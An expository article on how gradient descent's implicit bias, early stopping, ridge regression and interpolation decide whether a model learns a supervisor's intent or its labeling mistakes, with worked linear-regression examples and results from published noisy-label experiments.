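# How an optimizer's implicit bias affects what a model learns from flawed supervision

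## Intent, mistakes and the preferences of a training procedure

In supervised learning, a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object they show, film reviews marked positive or negative, or pairs of chatbot answers with the better one marked. The supervisor is whatever produces the labels, which may be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. The student is the model that trains on the labels. Supervisors get some labels wrong, and usually nobody knows which ones, so the student trains on all of them.

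Write f* for the intent, meaning the label the supervisor was trying to convey on each input, and e for the mistake. The label that the student receives is then

y = f* + e

Where the supervisor is right, e is zero. If the labels are +1 for yes and −1 for no, a wrong label has e = −2f*. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use nearly the same notation for human labeling. They borrow it from survey research, which treats an answer as a true value plus an error.

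The student sees the inputs and y but never f* and e separately, so it is unclear why it would learn f* and drop e. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, hoping that the student would learn what the supervisor intended without its mistakes. They also saw an obvious reason for doubt, since a student trained to match the supervisor's labels is trained to match its errors too. The students usually outperformed their supervisors, but they also copied some of the errors. Explaining both results requires looking at what training does.

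### Training by gradient descent

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network chains many such sums, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and a large one has billions of weights. The loss measures how far the model's predictions on the training examples are from the given labels. A common loss is the squared difference, summed over the examples.

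Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples to save time. An optimizer is any update rule of this kind.

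Developers often add early stopping and weight decay to the training procedure. Early stopping ends training before the loss on the given labels reaches its minimum. Typically the developer holds back some labeled examples, measures the error on them during training, and stops when that error starts to rise. If the held-back labels come from the same supervisor, they contain the same sorts of mistake. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction λ at each step, so each weight moves toward zero unless the gradient counteracts the shrinkage. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that for plain SGD this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss of λ/(2η) times the sum of the squared weights, where η is the learning rate. The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the gradient before each step.

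### Implicit bias in one equation

Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example. The input is (1, 2) and the label is 5, so fitting the label means solving

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The equation x + 2y = 5 has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5). The loss is zero at all of these solutions, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

Gradient descent still ends up at one particular solution. With the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, times the vector (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). This is the smallest solution, with squared weights that add up to 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0), 10 for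 (3, 1) and 6.25 for (0, 2.5).

Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favors them. Lafon and Thomas (2024) prove an example in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*. When a linear model has more weights than examples, and no example is a combination of the others, gradient descent from zero with a small enough step converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that training a linear model reaches the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. For example, if two weights fit the data whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, a run that starts at (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4).

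*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a neural network reaches in training, as well as how fast it gets there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, reports that the optimizer can determine which function a model learns even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

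This bias does not necessarily favor the true rule. Suppose the supervisor's rule was "five times the first number, ignore the second", which corresponds to the weights (5, 0). The label 5 on the input (1, 2) is then correct, but gradient descent from zero still returns the weights (1, 2). On a new input (1, 0), the student predicts 1 instead of the intended 5. Now suppose the intended weights were (1, 2), but the supervisor wrote 6 by accident. Gradient descent then returns (1.2, 2.4), which fits the wrong label exactly.

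The second case shows a limit of implicit bias in the strict sense, which chooses only among functions that fit every training label. It cannot remove a mistake on the input where it occurred, and can only affect how much the mistake changes predictions on other inputs. Early stopping and weight decay can reduce the mistake on the original input too, because they let the student fit labels only partly. In the example, stopping after one step leaves the weights at (0.5, 1) and the prediction at 2.5. Training to the end with a penalty of 2.5 times the squared weights gives the same answer. But with one example, both methods shrink the prediction just as much when the label is correct as when it is wrong. To reduce mistakes more than correct labels, they need many examples and some difference between the pattern of the correct labels and the pattern of the mistakes.

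### Random, class-dependent and input-dependent mistakes

Researchers usually sort label mistakes by what the chance of a mistake depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) sets out three cases.

In the simplest kind of labeling mistake, every item has the same chance of being mislabeled. For example, someone sorting photographs lets the mouse slip and clicks the neighboring button. In the standard model, called symmetric noise, a label in a task with K classes stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the K − 1 wrong classes with probability δ/(K − 1).

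The probability of a class-dependent mistake depends only on the item's true class. A worker who confuses cars with trucks, for example, will label many trucks "automobile" but very few frogs. A K × K table describes such a worker, where K is the number of classes and entry (i, j) is the probability that an item of class i receives label j.

Input-dependent mistakes arise from features of the particular item. For example, a smudge may close the gaps in a handwritten 5 so that it looks like an 8, or a photograph of a dog may lose contrast until only a cat-like silhouette is left. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give both examples in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, where they produce such mistakes deliberately by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers relabel them. Labeling rules written by people also make input-dependent mistakes. One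 rule in the benchmark that Chibane and colleagues use marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive, which would include a negative review saying that such a pleasant actor deserved a better film.

A mouse slip is a random mistake, since nothing in the photograph predicts it. The "pleasant" error is systematic because a function of the input predicts it, in this case a very simple one. Class-dependent mistakes fall in between. A photograph of a truck is more likely to be mislabeled, but nothing else in the photograph predicts whether it will be.

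The distinction matters even before considering the optimizer. Given unlimited examples, the function with the lowest squared loss is the average label at each input, f*(x) + E[e | x], where E[e | x] is the average mistake on input x. Random mistakes that average to zero at each input therefore don't change this function. In a ten-class task with symmetric noise, the true class remains the most frequent label until 90% of the labels are wrong. Systematic mistakes do not average out, however much data there is. Burns and colleagues note that in their setup, a student that fitted infinitely many labels from a weaker model would become a copy of that model.

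So it matters which kind of mistake real supervisors make, and evidence suggests that many of their mistakes are systematic. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Three workers labeled each image, and a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Workers confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25–30% of cases, far more than any other pair. A majority vote of the three cut the error rate to 9%. The vote would have cut it to about 6% if the workers had erred independently and their wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other classes, so they were often mislabeling the same images.

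Part of that overlap could come from some classes being harder than others, so the researchers tested whether the mistakes also depended on the image itself. They split the images of each class into five groups by visual similarity and compared the mistakes across groups with artificial mistakes made at the same class-by-class rates. The human mistakes varied between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). In a companion set with a hundred classes, the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so even averaging over unlimited labels from these workers would get those classes wrong.

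The structure in human labeling mistakes also hurts the networks trained on them. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the human labels scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower than those trained on artificial labels with the same class-by-class error rates. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only about one point, and a training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better on the human mistakes than on the artificial ones. Still, the usual experiment, which flips labels at random, probably makes the problem look easier than it is.

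The same is true of text labels. Chew and colleagues split labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, and momentary lapses such as fatigue. They analyzed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. All three sources contributed to errors, and item difficulty contributed most. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. For a typical annotator, they estimate that this raises the probability of a wrong label from roughly 6% to 35%. These figures call for some caution because the ambiguous items were identified partly from the annotators' disagreements.

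Some mistakes come from the way developers now collect labels. Annotators often check labels suggested by an AI system instead of starting from nothing. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied this practice and found that people with a favorable view of AI left more wrong suggestions uncorrected, while people with a negative view more often changed correct ones. A wrong suggestion left uncorrected is the suggesting model's own error, so it is a function of the input. When people compare chatbot answers, they tend to pick the longer one and the one that agrees with what they already believe, according to studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Length is one of the easiest features for a model to learn.

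### Why the intent has to be easier to fit

An optimizer has no access to the supervisor's intent. The gradient depends on the inputs, the weights and y, so it is the same regardless of which part of y the supervisor meant and which part is a mistake.

Suppose two supervisors both label film reviews as positive whenever they contain the word "pleasant". One uses the word as a shortcut for whether the reviewer liked the film, while the other wants a list of reviews that contain the word. Their labels are identical, so the same training procedure, starting from the same weights and using the same order of examples, produces the same student for both. If that student has learned to look for the word, it does what the second supervisor wanted but makes many mistakes by the first supervisor's standard. No choice of optimizer, stopping time or weight decay can give both supervisors what they want,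 because each choice still produces the same student for both.

f* can therefore have an advantage only if it is easier to fit than f* + e. "Easier" can mean that gradient descent fits it in fewer steps, so early stopping can keep the intent and leave out the mistakes. It can also mean that f* can be expressed with smaller weights, so weight decay and the bias toward small solutions favor it. Vardi gives a textbook example of the favorable case, in which the points follow a smooth cubic curve plus a little random noise. A degree-8 polynomial fits the points more closely than a cubic does but is further from the curve. A preference for simple functions helps here because the intent is simple and the mistakes are not.

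The "pleasant" rule may well be easier to learn than the intended task, since spotting one word is simpler than judging whether a reviewer enjoyed a film. How easy a task is to learn also depends on the student model. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because a large language model has already learned a great deal from text before it sees the first label, so it may already represent the intended task well and need only a small push toward it. A model starting from random weights lacks this knowledge.

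Whether f* or f* + e is easier to learn thus depends on the model, the optimizer and the kind of mistake. In linear regression, we can answer this exactly, because we can calculate how much of each part of the labels gradient descent has fitted after any number of steps.

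## Early stopping in linear regression

Linear regression trains a linear model with the squared-error loss. The labels split into separate parts, and gradient descent fits each part at its own constant rate. A short formula gives the share of each part that the student has learned at any stopping time. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace early stopping to applied mathematics in the 1970s and neural networks in the 1980s.

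### The spectral filter

Let X be the table of inputs, with one row for each of the n training examples. Let w be the list of weights, y the list of labels and f = Xw the list of predictions. The loss is

(1/2n) × the sum of (label − prediction)²

The algebra is simplest if the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, so that the weights move continuously. This idealized process is called gradient flow. Its time t corresponds to the step size times the number of steps, and ordinary gradient descent stays close to it if the steps are small enough. The weights move at the rate Xᵀ(y − f)/n, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by X gives the rate at which the predictions move:

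df/dt = K(y − f), where K = XXᵀ/n

K is a matrix of similarities between examples. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of their inputs divided by n. An error on one example therefore also changes the predictions on similar examples.

K mixes most patterns of error together, but it only rescales others. If the errors across the training set form a pattern u that K only rescales, then Ku = λu, where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. (From here on, λ means an eigenvalue, not the weight-decay fraction.) There are n of these patterns, all at right angles to each other, and any list of labels is a weighted sum of them. Each pattern is a direction, and it is strong if its eigenvalue is large and weak if its eigenvalue is small.

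Within one direction, the equation involves only single numbers. If y_u is the part of the labels that lies along u, and f_u is the matching part of the predictions, then

df_u/dt = λ(y_u − f_u)

The remaining error shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so it decays exponentially. Training starts from zero weights, so the predictions start at zero and the error starts at y_u. At time t the error is e^(−λt) y_u, which leaves

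f_u = (1 − e^(−λt)) y_u

The factor 1 − e^(−λt) is the spectral filter of early stopping. With a finite step size η, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The single example with input (1, 2) has λ = 1² + 2² = 5 and used a step size of 0.1, so each step halved the error.

Ridge regression has a filter too. It minimizes the same loss plus α/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the kind of penalty that weight decay amounts to under plain SGD. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel. In each direction this means λ(y_u − f_u) = αf_u, so

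f_u = λ/(λ + α) × y_u

For a concrete case, take four training inputs with two numbers each: (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Labels that follow the sign of the first number form the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which has eigenvalue 1. Labels that follow the sign of the second number form the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which has eigenvalue 0.01. The student can fit the first pattern with a weight of 1, but it needs a weight of 10 to fit the second. Stopping at t = 5 and using ridge regression with α = 1/t = 0.2 keep these shares of the labels:

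| Direction | Eigenvalue | Early stopping, t = 5 | Ridge, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Weak | 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Early stopping therefore keeps almost all of a mistake in the strong direction and removes nearly all of the same mistake in the weak direction. Ridge does about the same in the weak direction but shrinks the mistake in the strong direction noticeably more, because it applies the same penalty in every direction. Ali and colleagues prove that early stopping exactly solves a ridge-like problem in which each direction has its own penalty, λ/(e^(λt) − 1). At t = 5 this penalty is 0.195 in the weak direction and 0.007 in the strong one.

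In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) recovered these penalties from trained models. They stopped linear models after 500 steps and looked for the penalty whose gradient would cancel the remaining gradient of the loss. Runs on ten datasets were enough to recover the full set of penalties the theory predicts.

### When the filter keeps the intent and when it removes it

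The labels are the sum of the intent and the mistake, and the filter scales that sum in each direction. In any one direction, the student therefore learns the same fraction of both. Early stopping can separate them only if the intent lies in the strong directions and the mistake in the weak ones.

Suppose the supervisor intends to label the four examples 1, 1, −1 and −1, but mistakenly adds half the weak pattern. The student then receives the labels 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. At t = 5 it predicts about 1.02, 0.97, −0.97 and −1.02. The mean squared distance from the intended labels is 0.25 for the supervisor's labels and 0.0006 for the student's predictions.

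If the two directions are swapped, the supervisor means (1, −1, 1, −1) and the mistake is half the strong pattern, so the labels are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. All four have the right sign. At t = 5 the student predicts about 0.55, 0.45, −0.45 and −0.55, which gets the sign wrong on the two middle examples. Its mean squared distance from the intent is 1.15, compared with 0.25 for the supervisor's labels and 1 for predicting zero every time. The two signs stay wrong until about t = 69. Stopping early in this case removes most of the intended pattern while keeping the mistake, so the student would have done better to train until it reproduced the labels.

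The strength of a direction can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If the second number in the example is a length in meters, converting it to centimeters multiplies the number by 100 and its eigenvalue by 10,000, from 0.01 to 100. The weak direction becomes the strong one, although the supervisor's intent and mistakes haven't changed.

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) reports a similar reversal in simulated regression problems. It compares plain gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which rescales each step so that the model learns weak directions at closer to the same rate as strong ones. When the target had its largest weights in the weak directions, natural gradient descent reached a lower error, even when each method was stopped at its best time. When the weights had no preferred direction, plain gradient descent with early stopping did better.

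Random mistakes are usually the favorable case for early stopping. If they are independent across examples and equally large on average, they spread evenly over all n directions, and most of those directions may be weak. Suppose 100 examples give 5 directions with eigenvalue 1 and 95 with eigenvalue 0.01, and all of the intent lies in the 5 strong directions. Stopping at t = 5 keeps 99.3% of the intent but, on average, only about 5% of the squared size of the mistakes. Nearly all of that 5% lies in the strong directions, where any stopping time that removed it would also remove the intent.

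Systematic mistakes need not spread out in this way. The errors of the "pleasant" rule for film reviews depend on whether a review contains one word. If that word accounts for much of the variation in the inputs, the errors lie largely in strong directions and the student learns them early.

Even with random mistakes, stopping early does not always help. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) works out when it helps for kernel methods, which are linear regression on a large fixed set of features computed from the input. In the cases where it helps, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues have the most noise per unit of signal, and training fits those directions last.

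### Choosing the stopping time

If the mistakes are random, there is a best share to keep in each direction. Suppose the intent has squared size a² in some direction and the mistake has average squared size σ². The expected squared error at time t is then

a² e^(−2λt) + σ² (1 − e^(−λt))²

The first term is the intent that the student has not learned yet, and it falls over time. The second is the mistake that the student has already learned, and it rises. Their sum is smallest when the student keeps the share a²/(a² + σ²), which it reaches at

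t = ln(1 + a²/σ²)/λ

This time differs from one direction to the next, but training has to stop in all of them at once. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, estimate a single stopping time from the average eigenvalue. They tested the estimate on inputs from two standard image datasets, with labels from a random linear rule plus noise. For most step-size schedules, it was close to the best stopping time, and where it was further off, stopping at either time gave a similar error. Stopping early made little difference when the step sizes shrank so fast that training stalled before it could fit much noise.

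An older method, the discrepancy principle, requires knowing only the size of the noise. According to *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026), training should stop after it has recovered the stable parts of the signal and before it fits the noise. The principle stops training when the training error has fallen to the noise level, because the error that remains once the signal is recovered should be about the size of the noise.

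This works only if the student learns the intent before the mistakes. In the four-example problem, the mistakes have a mean squared size of 0.25 whether they lie in the weak direction or the strong one. With the intent in the strong direction, the training error falls to 0.25 at about t = 2.25, when the student's squared distance from the intent is 0.01. With the directions swapped, the training error takes until about t = 69 to reach 0.25. By then the student has learned all of the mistakes and half of the intent, and its squared distance from the intent is 0.5, twice the supervisor's.

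Held-back labels from the same supervisor have a related weakness. They show when the student starts to fit random mistakes, because those differ from one set of examples to the next. But if the mistakes are systematic, the error on the held-back labels can keep falling while the student learns them.

### How early stopping compares with ridge regression

Early stopping and ridge both favor strong directions, which suggests that they perform about equally well. Ali and colleagues prove that, at every stopping time t, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with α = 1/t.

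The proof compares the two filters one direction at a time. With x = λt, early stopping leaves a share e^(−x) of the intent unlearned, and ridge leaves 1/(1 + x), which is at least as large. Early stopping can keep more of the mistakes than ridge, but at most 1.2985 times as much. The error depends on the squares of these shares, so early stopping's error is at most about 1.69 (1.2985²) times ridge's.

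The theorem assumes that the intended function is linear and that the mistakes average to zero, are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. It needs no condition on the inputs. It holds for any intended weights when the error is measured in the weights or on the training inputs. For error on new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over intended weights with no preferred direction, and left open whether it holds for every set of weights.

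If the intended weights have no preferred direction and both methods use their best setting, the bound is tighter, and the error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two methods' lowest errors differed by less than half a percent.

The connection also extends beyond squared error. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, study gradient descent on any smooth convex loss, including the logistic regression loss for yes-or-no labels. Gradient descent on such a loss doesn't learn separate directions at fixed rates, but they show that the weights after T steps of size η still come close to minimizing the loss plus a ridge penalty proportional to 1/(ηT). Their bounds are looser than those for squared error.

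Two recent results seem to contradict each other. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gradient descent with early stopping dominates ridge regression. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) concludes that early stopping cannot match the best ridge regression, except in trivial cases.

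Wu and colleagues allow the intent to lie in any direction. They show that for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's error on new inputs is at most a constant times ridge's. This largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open, though the constant can be larger than 1.69. The proof also needs more assumptions, namely that the inputs are built from independent components without extreme values and that the intent isn't too large relative to the noise.

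The word "dominates" refers to the fact that, on some problems, the error of gradient descent falls faster than that of ridge as the number of examples n grows, even if ridge uses its best penalty. In one class of problems, the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i², where i is the rank of the direction, and the intent is heavily concentrated in the strongest directions. For this class, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give an error for gradient descent that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−0.92). The class includes problems on which the error of ridge shrinks no faster than n^(−0.80).

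Ridge does worse here because it shrinks the strong directions too much. Suppressing mistakes in the weak directions requires a sizable α, which also removes a share α/(λ + α) of the intent in the strong ones. With early stopping, the lost share falls exponentially with training time. In the two-eigenvalue example, ridge loses 16.7% of the intent in the strong direction and early stopping loses 0.7%.

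Statisticians call this the saturation effect because, beyond a certain point, making the intent easier to learn no longer helps ridge. *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) traces the idea to work on inverse problems in the 1990s. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment with a very smooth target function, where gradient flow had a smaller worst-case error than ridge with α = 1/t. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) proves that saturation also occurs for less smooth targets when the number of input dimensions grows along with the number of examples.

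Stark and Steinberger assume instead that the intended weights have no preferred direction. The intent's squared size a² in a direction is then, on average, proportional to the eigenvalue λ. Putting this into the formula for the best share, a²/(a² + σ²), gives λ/(λ + α) for a suitable α. This is the ridge filter, so ridge with that α keeps the best share in every direction. Early stopping keeps the wrong share in at least one direction if there are two or more different positive eigenvalues, because for any t the curve 1 − e^(−λt) meets the ridge curve at no more than one of them.

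The two results therefore rest on different assumptions about the intent and different standards of comparison. Stark and Steinberger ask whether early stopping can exactly match the best ridge error. Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, so a method that is always 3% worse counts as equally good. They point out that the two methods are equivalent by this measure if the weights have no preferred direction. Stark and Steinberger say that their own results don't hold if, for example, the intent lies along the strongest direction.

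The problem with 5 strong and 95 weak directions shows how much the assumption matters. If the intended weights have no preferred direction, and the intent has ten times the squared size of the mistakes in each strong direction, ridge does slightly better. With the best penalty, its expected squared error on the training inputs is 13.2% of the squared size of the mistakes, compared with 13.6% for early stopping at the best time. If all of the intent is instead in the strong directions, with a total squared size 100 times that of the mistakes, early stopping does much better, at 5.4% compared with 18.5% for ridge.

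Stark and Steinberger show that if the loss already includes the best ridge penalty or a larger one, the error falls with every step of gradient descent, provided the steps are small enough. Stopping early then only makes the student worse. Sonthalia and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion and saw it in their image experiments with a penalty 1.5 times the best value. Both proofs again assume that the intended weights have no preferred direction.

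These error comparisons assume random mistakes that average to zero. If the mistakes are systematic, the filters still give the share that each method keeps, but the bounds on the total error no longer apply. If an intent and a systematic mistake lie in the same direction, the model learns them in the same proportion as they appear in the supervisor's labels, whatever the stopping time or ridge penalty.

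## Training until every label is fitted

If gradient descent keeps running, the share it has learned of each direction, 1 − e^(−λt), approaches 1, even for weak directions. A linear model with more weights than examples then fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. The model may still do well on new inputs, depending on which directions it uses to fit the wrong labels.

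### The minimum-norm interpolator

Gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest of the interpolating solutions, the minimum-norm interpolator:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Substituting y = f* + e splits the weights in two:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹f* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e

The first part is what the student would have learned from perfect labels. The second part comes entirely from the mistakes in the labels and disturbs the prediction on every new input it overlaps with. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this disturbance is small.

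In a small example, each of 100 training inputs has a number in a shared slot, +1 or −1, which is also the intended label. Each input also has a private slot, which holds √10 for that input and 0 for every other. The supervisor gets 10 of the 100 labels wrong at random. The minimum-norm interpolator puts a weight of 80/110, or about 0.73, on the shared slot, where 80 is the 90 correct labels minus the 10 wrong ones, and 110 is the number of examples plus the square of √10. The private slots supply the rest of each training label, which has size 0.27 for a correct label and 1.73 for a wrong one.

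A new input has its private number in a slot that training never updated, so the weight there is zero. The student therefore predicts 0.73 times the shared number and gets the sign right every time, even though it fitted ten wrong labels in training.

The private slots work like a ridge penalty. The student keeps 100/110 of the pattern it would otherwise learn on the shared number, the same fraction that ridge regression with α = 0.1 would keep without the private numbers. Like any ridge penalty, this one can be too strong. If the private numbers were √1000, the weight on the shared number would be only 0.07, because the private slots would absorb most of the intent as well.

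### How many weak directions it takes

Real inputs don't come with private slots, but a very large number of weak directions can do the same job. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the directions in which inputs vary, now across the whole population of inputs instead of the training set. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues use two measures of how many directions the rest amount to:

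r_k = (sum of λᵢ over i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λᵢ over i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² over i > k)

If the remaining directions are m equally weak ones, both measures equal m. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n, the number of examples. When k* is small compared with n, mistakes with variance σ² add an expected error on new inputs of about

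σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

up to constant factors. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, each term is 0.01, so the mistakes add an error of the order of 2% of their own variance. Halving the number of weak directions doubles the second term. There is also a condition that protects the intent. The sum of all the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, has to be small compared with n, and this is what fails when the private numbers are √1000.

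These requirements are hard to meet together, because the eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave many weak directions, yet their sum must stay small. For a fixed distribution of inputs with infinitely many directions, very few rates of decay satisfy both. Among eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) × ln(i+1)^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 do. The requirements are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

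The conditions also depend on which measure of size the student minimizes. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other measures. For the sum of absolute weights, it finds that results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

### Kernel regression and the neural tangent kernel

This analysis also applies to kernel regression, which can fit curved functions. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, for example, is e^(−distance/width), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The student's prediction on a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with the weights chosen to fit the labels. This is still minimum-norm linear regression on fixed features, so eigenvalues and directions have the same meaning as before.

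The neural tangent kernel connects this to neural networks. For a given input, the gradient of a network's output measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. It is large when adjusting the weights to correct the prediction on one input also shifts the prediction on the other. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that these gradients barely change, so training by gradient descent is nearly the same as kernel regression with this kernel.

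Networks of ordinary width change their features as they learn, so the match is only approximate. Bartlett and colleagues call the very wide setting "somewhat unrealistic" and note that their theorem doesn't strictly apply even there, because it requires inputs built from independent components.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, asked what happens to kernel regression as the number of examples grows without limit and the labels contain random noise. They distinguish three outcomes:

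| Outcome | Error on new inputs in the limit | Eigenvalues of the kernel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest possible | i⁻¹ × (log i)^(−α), with α > 1 | No well-known kernel in a fixed number of dimensions |
| Tempered | A constant amount above the lowest | i^(−α), with α > 1 | Laplace kernel; neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | i^(−log i) or faster | Gaussian kernel, e^(−distance²/width²) |

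(A ReLU network is one whose nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero.) In classification, catastrophic overfitting means doing no better than guessing.

How fast the eigenvalues decay determines how many directions fit the mistakes. If they decay slowly, many directions beyond the nth are nearly as strong as the nth, and the mistakes spread thinly over them. If they decay quickly, the student has in effect only n directions for n labels, like a polynomial with n coefficients fitted to n noisy points, which swings wildly between those points.

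In the tempered case, the squared error, measured against noisy test labels, approaches a limit of ασ². The noise variance, σ², is unavoidable, so fitting the mistakes adds (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace and ReLU kernels on d-dimensional data, α is (d + 1)/d, so the added error is σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that have not been fully proved. In simulations with 1,024 examples and eigenvalues that followed an exact power law, the error was close to ασ².

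Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting mainly where the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data. Mallinar and colleagues kept the task fixed and added examples, which is closer to what a developer does when collecting more labels. In that setting, interpolating kernels usually show tempered overfitting, though it becomes milder as the dimension rises.

The nearest-neighbor rule is a simple example. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example, and it fits every training label because each training input is its own closest example. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random. With plenty of data, the closest example is almost identical to the new input and has the same intended label, but there is a 10% chance that the supervisor mislabeled it. The student is therefore wrong on 10% of new inputs, as often as the supervisor. Adding more data doesn't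 help, because the closest example is still mislabeled 10% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, a student that took a majority vote of the nine closest examples would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but it would no longer fit every training label.

### Deep networks trained to the end

Deep image classifiers behaved much like the nearest-neighbor rule. Mallinar and colleagues trained 28-layer networks to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, after flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. They also used the original ten classes, with up to 90% of the labels wrong. In networks that had fitted all their labels, the error on correctly labeled test images settled above zero as the training set grew. In the two-class experiments, it rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. A small interpolating network also failed to learn a task whose correct answer was always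 "1", even with only slight label noise and as many as 360,000 examples.

Stopping early reduced the harm from wrong labels. One experiment trained networks to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers. When the stopping point was chosen using held-back labels, the error approached zero as the data grew, even with a sizable share of wrong labels. When the same kind of network was trained to the end, its error rose about linearly with that share. Small networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even showed the same contrast between one pass through the data and full training. The paper therefore classes deep networks that fit every label as tempered and early-stopped ones as benign, though its evidence comes from datasets of moderate size.

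*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* found that early stopping helps some models more than others. Its experiments used 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs, and 1,400 automobiles labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. In shallow networks and models with fixed features, the error on new images of cats and dogs fell, then rose as the models fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error after fitting every random label, and their error barely rose afterwards.

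An automobile looks nothing like a cat, so memorizing its label might be unusually harmless. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with coin-flip labels on 1,400 cats and dogs. The deeper networks with enough weights again did best after fitting all the labels. Some later got visibly worse, but less so than the shallow networks.

These results are compatible with tempered overfitting, because the error can stay flat after the network has fitted the wrong labels and still be above the best possible error. Mallinar and colleagues compared the final error with the best possible one as the data grew, while the cat-and-dog experiments followed single runs on a fixed dataset. This difference doesn't explain why stopping early clearly helped the deep networks on house numbers. The share of wrong labels doesn't obviously explain it either, because the cat-and-dog pattern remained when the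 share of coin-flip labels was raised to 80%, although those labels were on automobiles.

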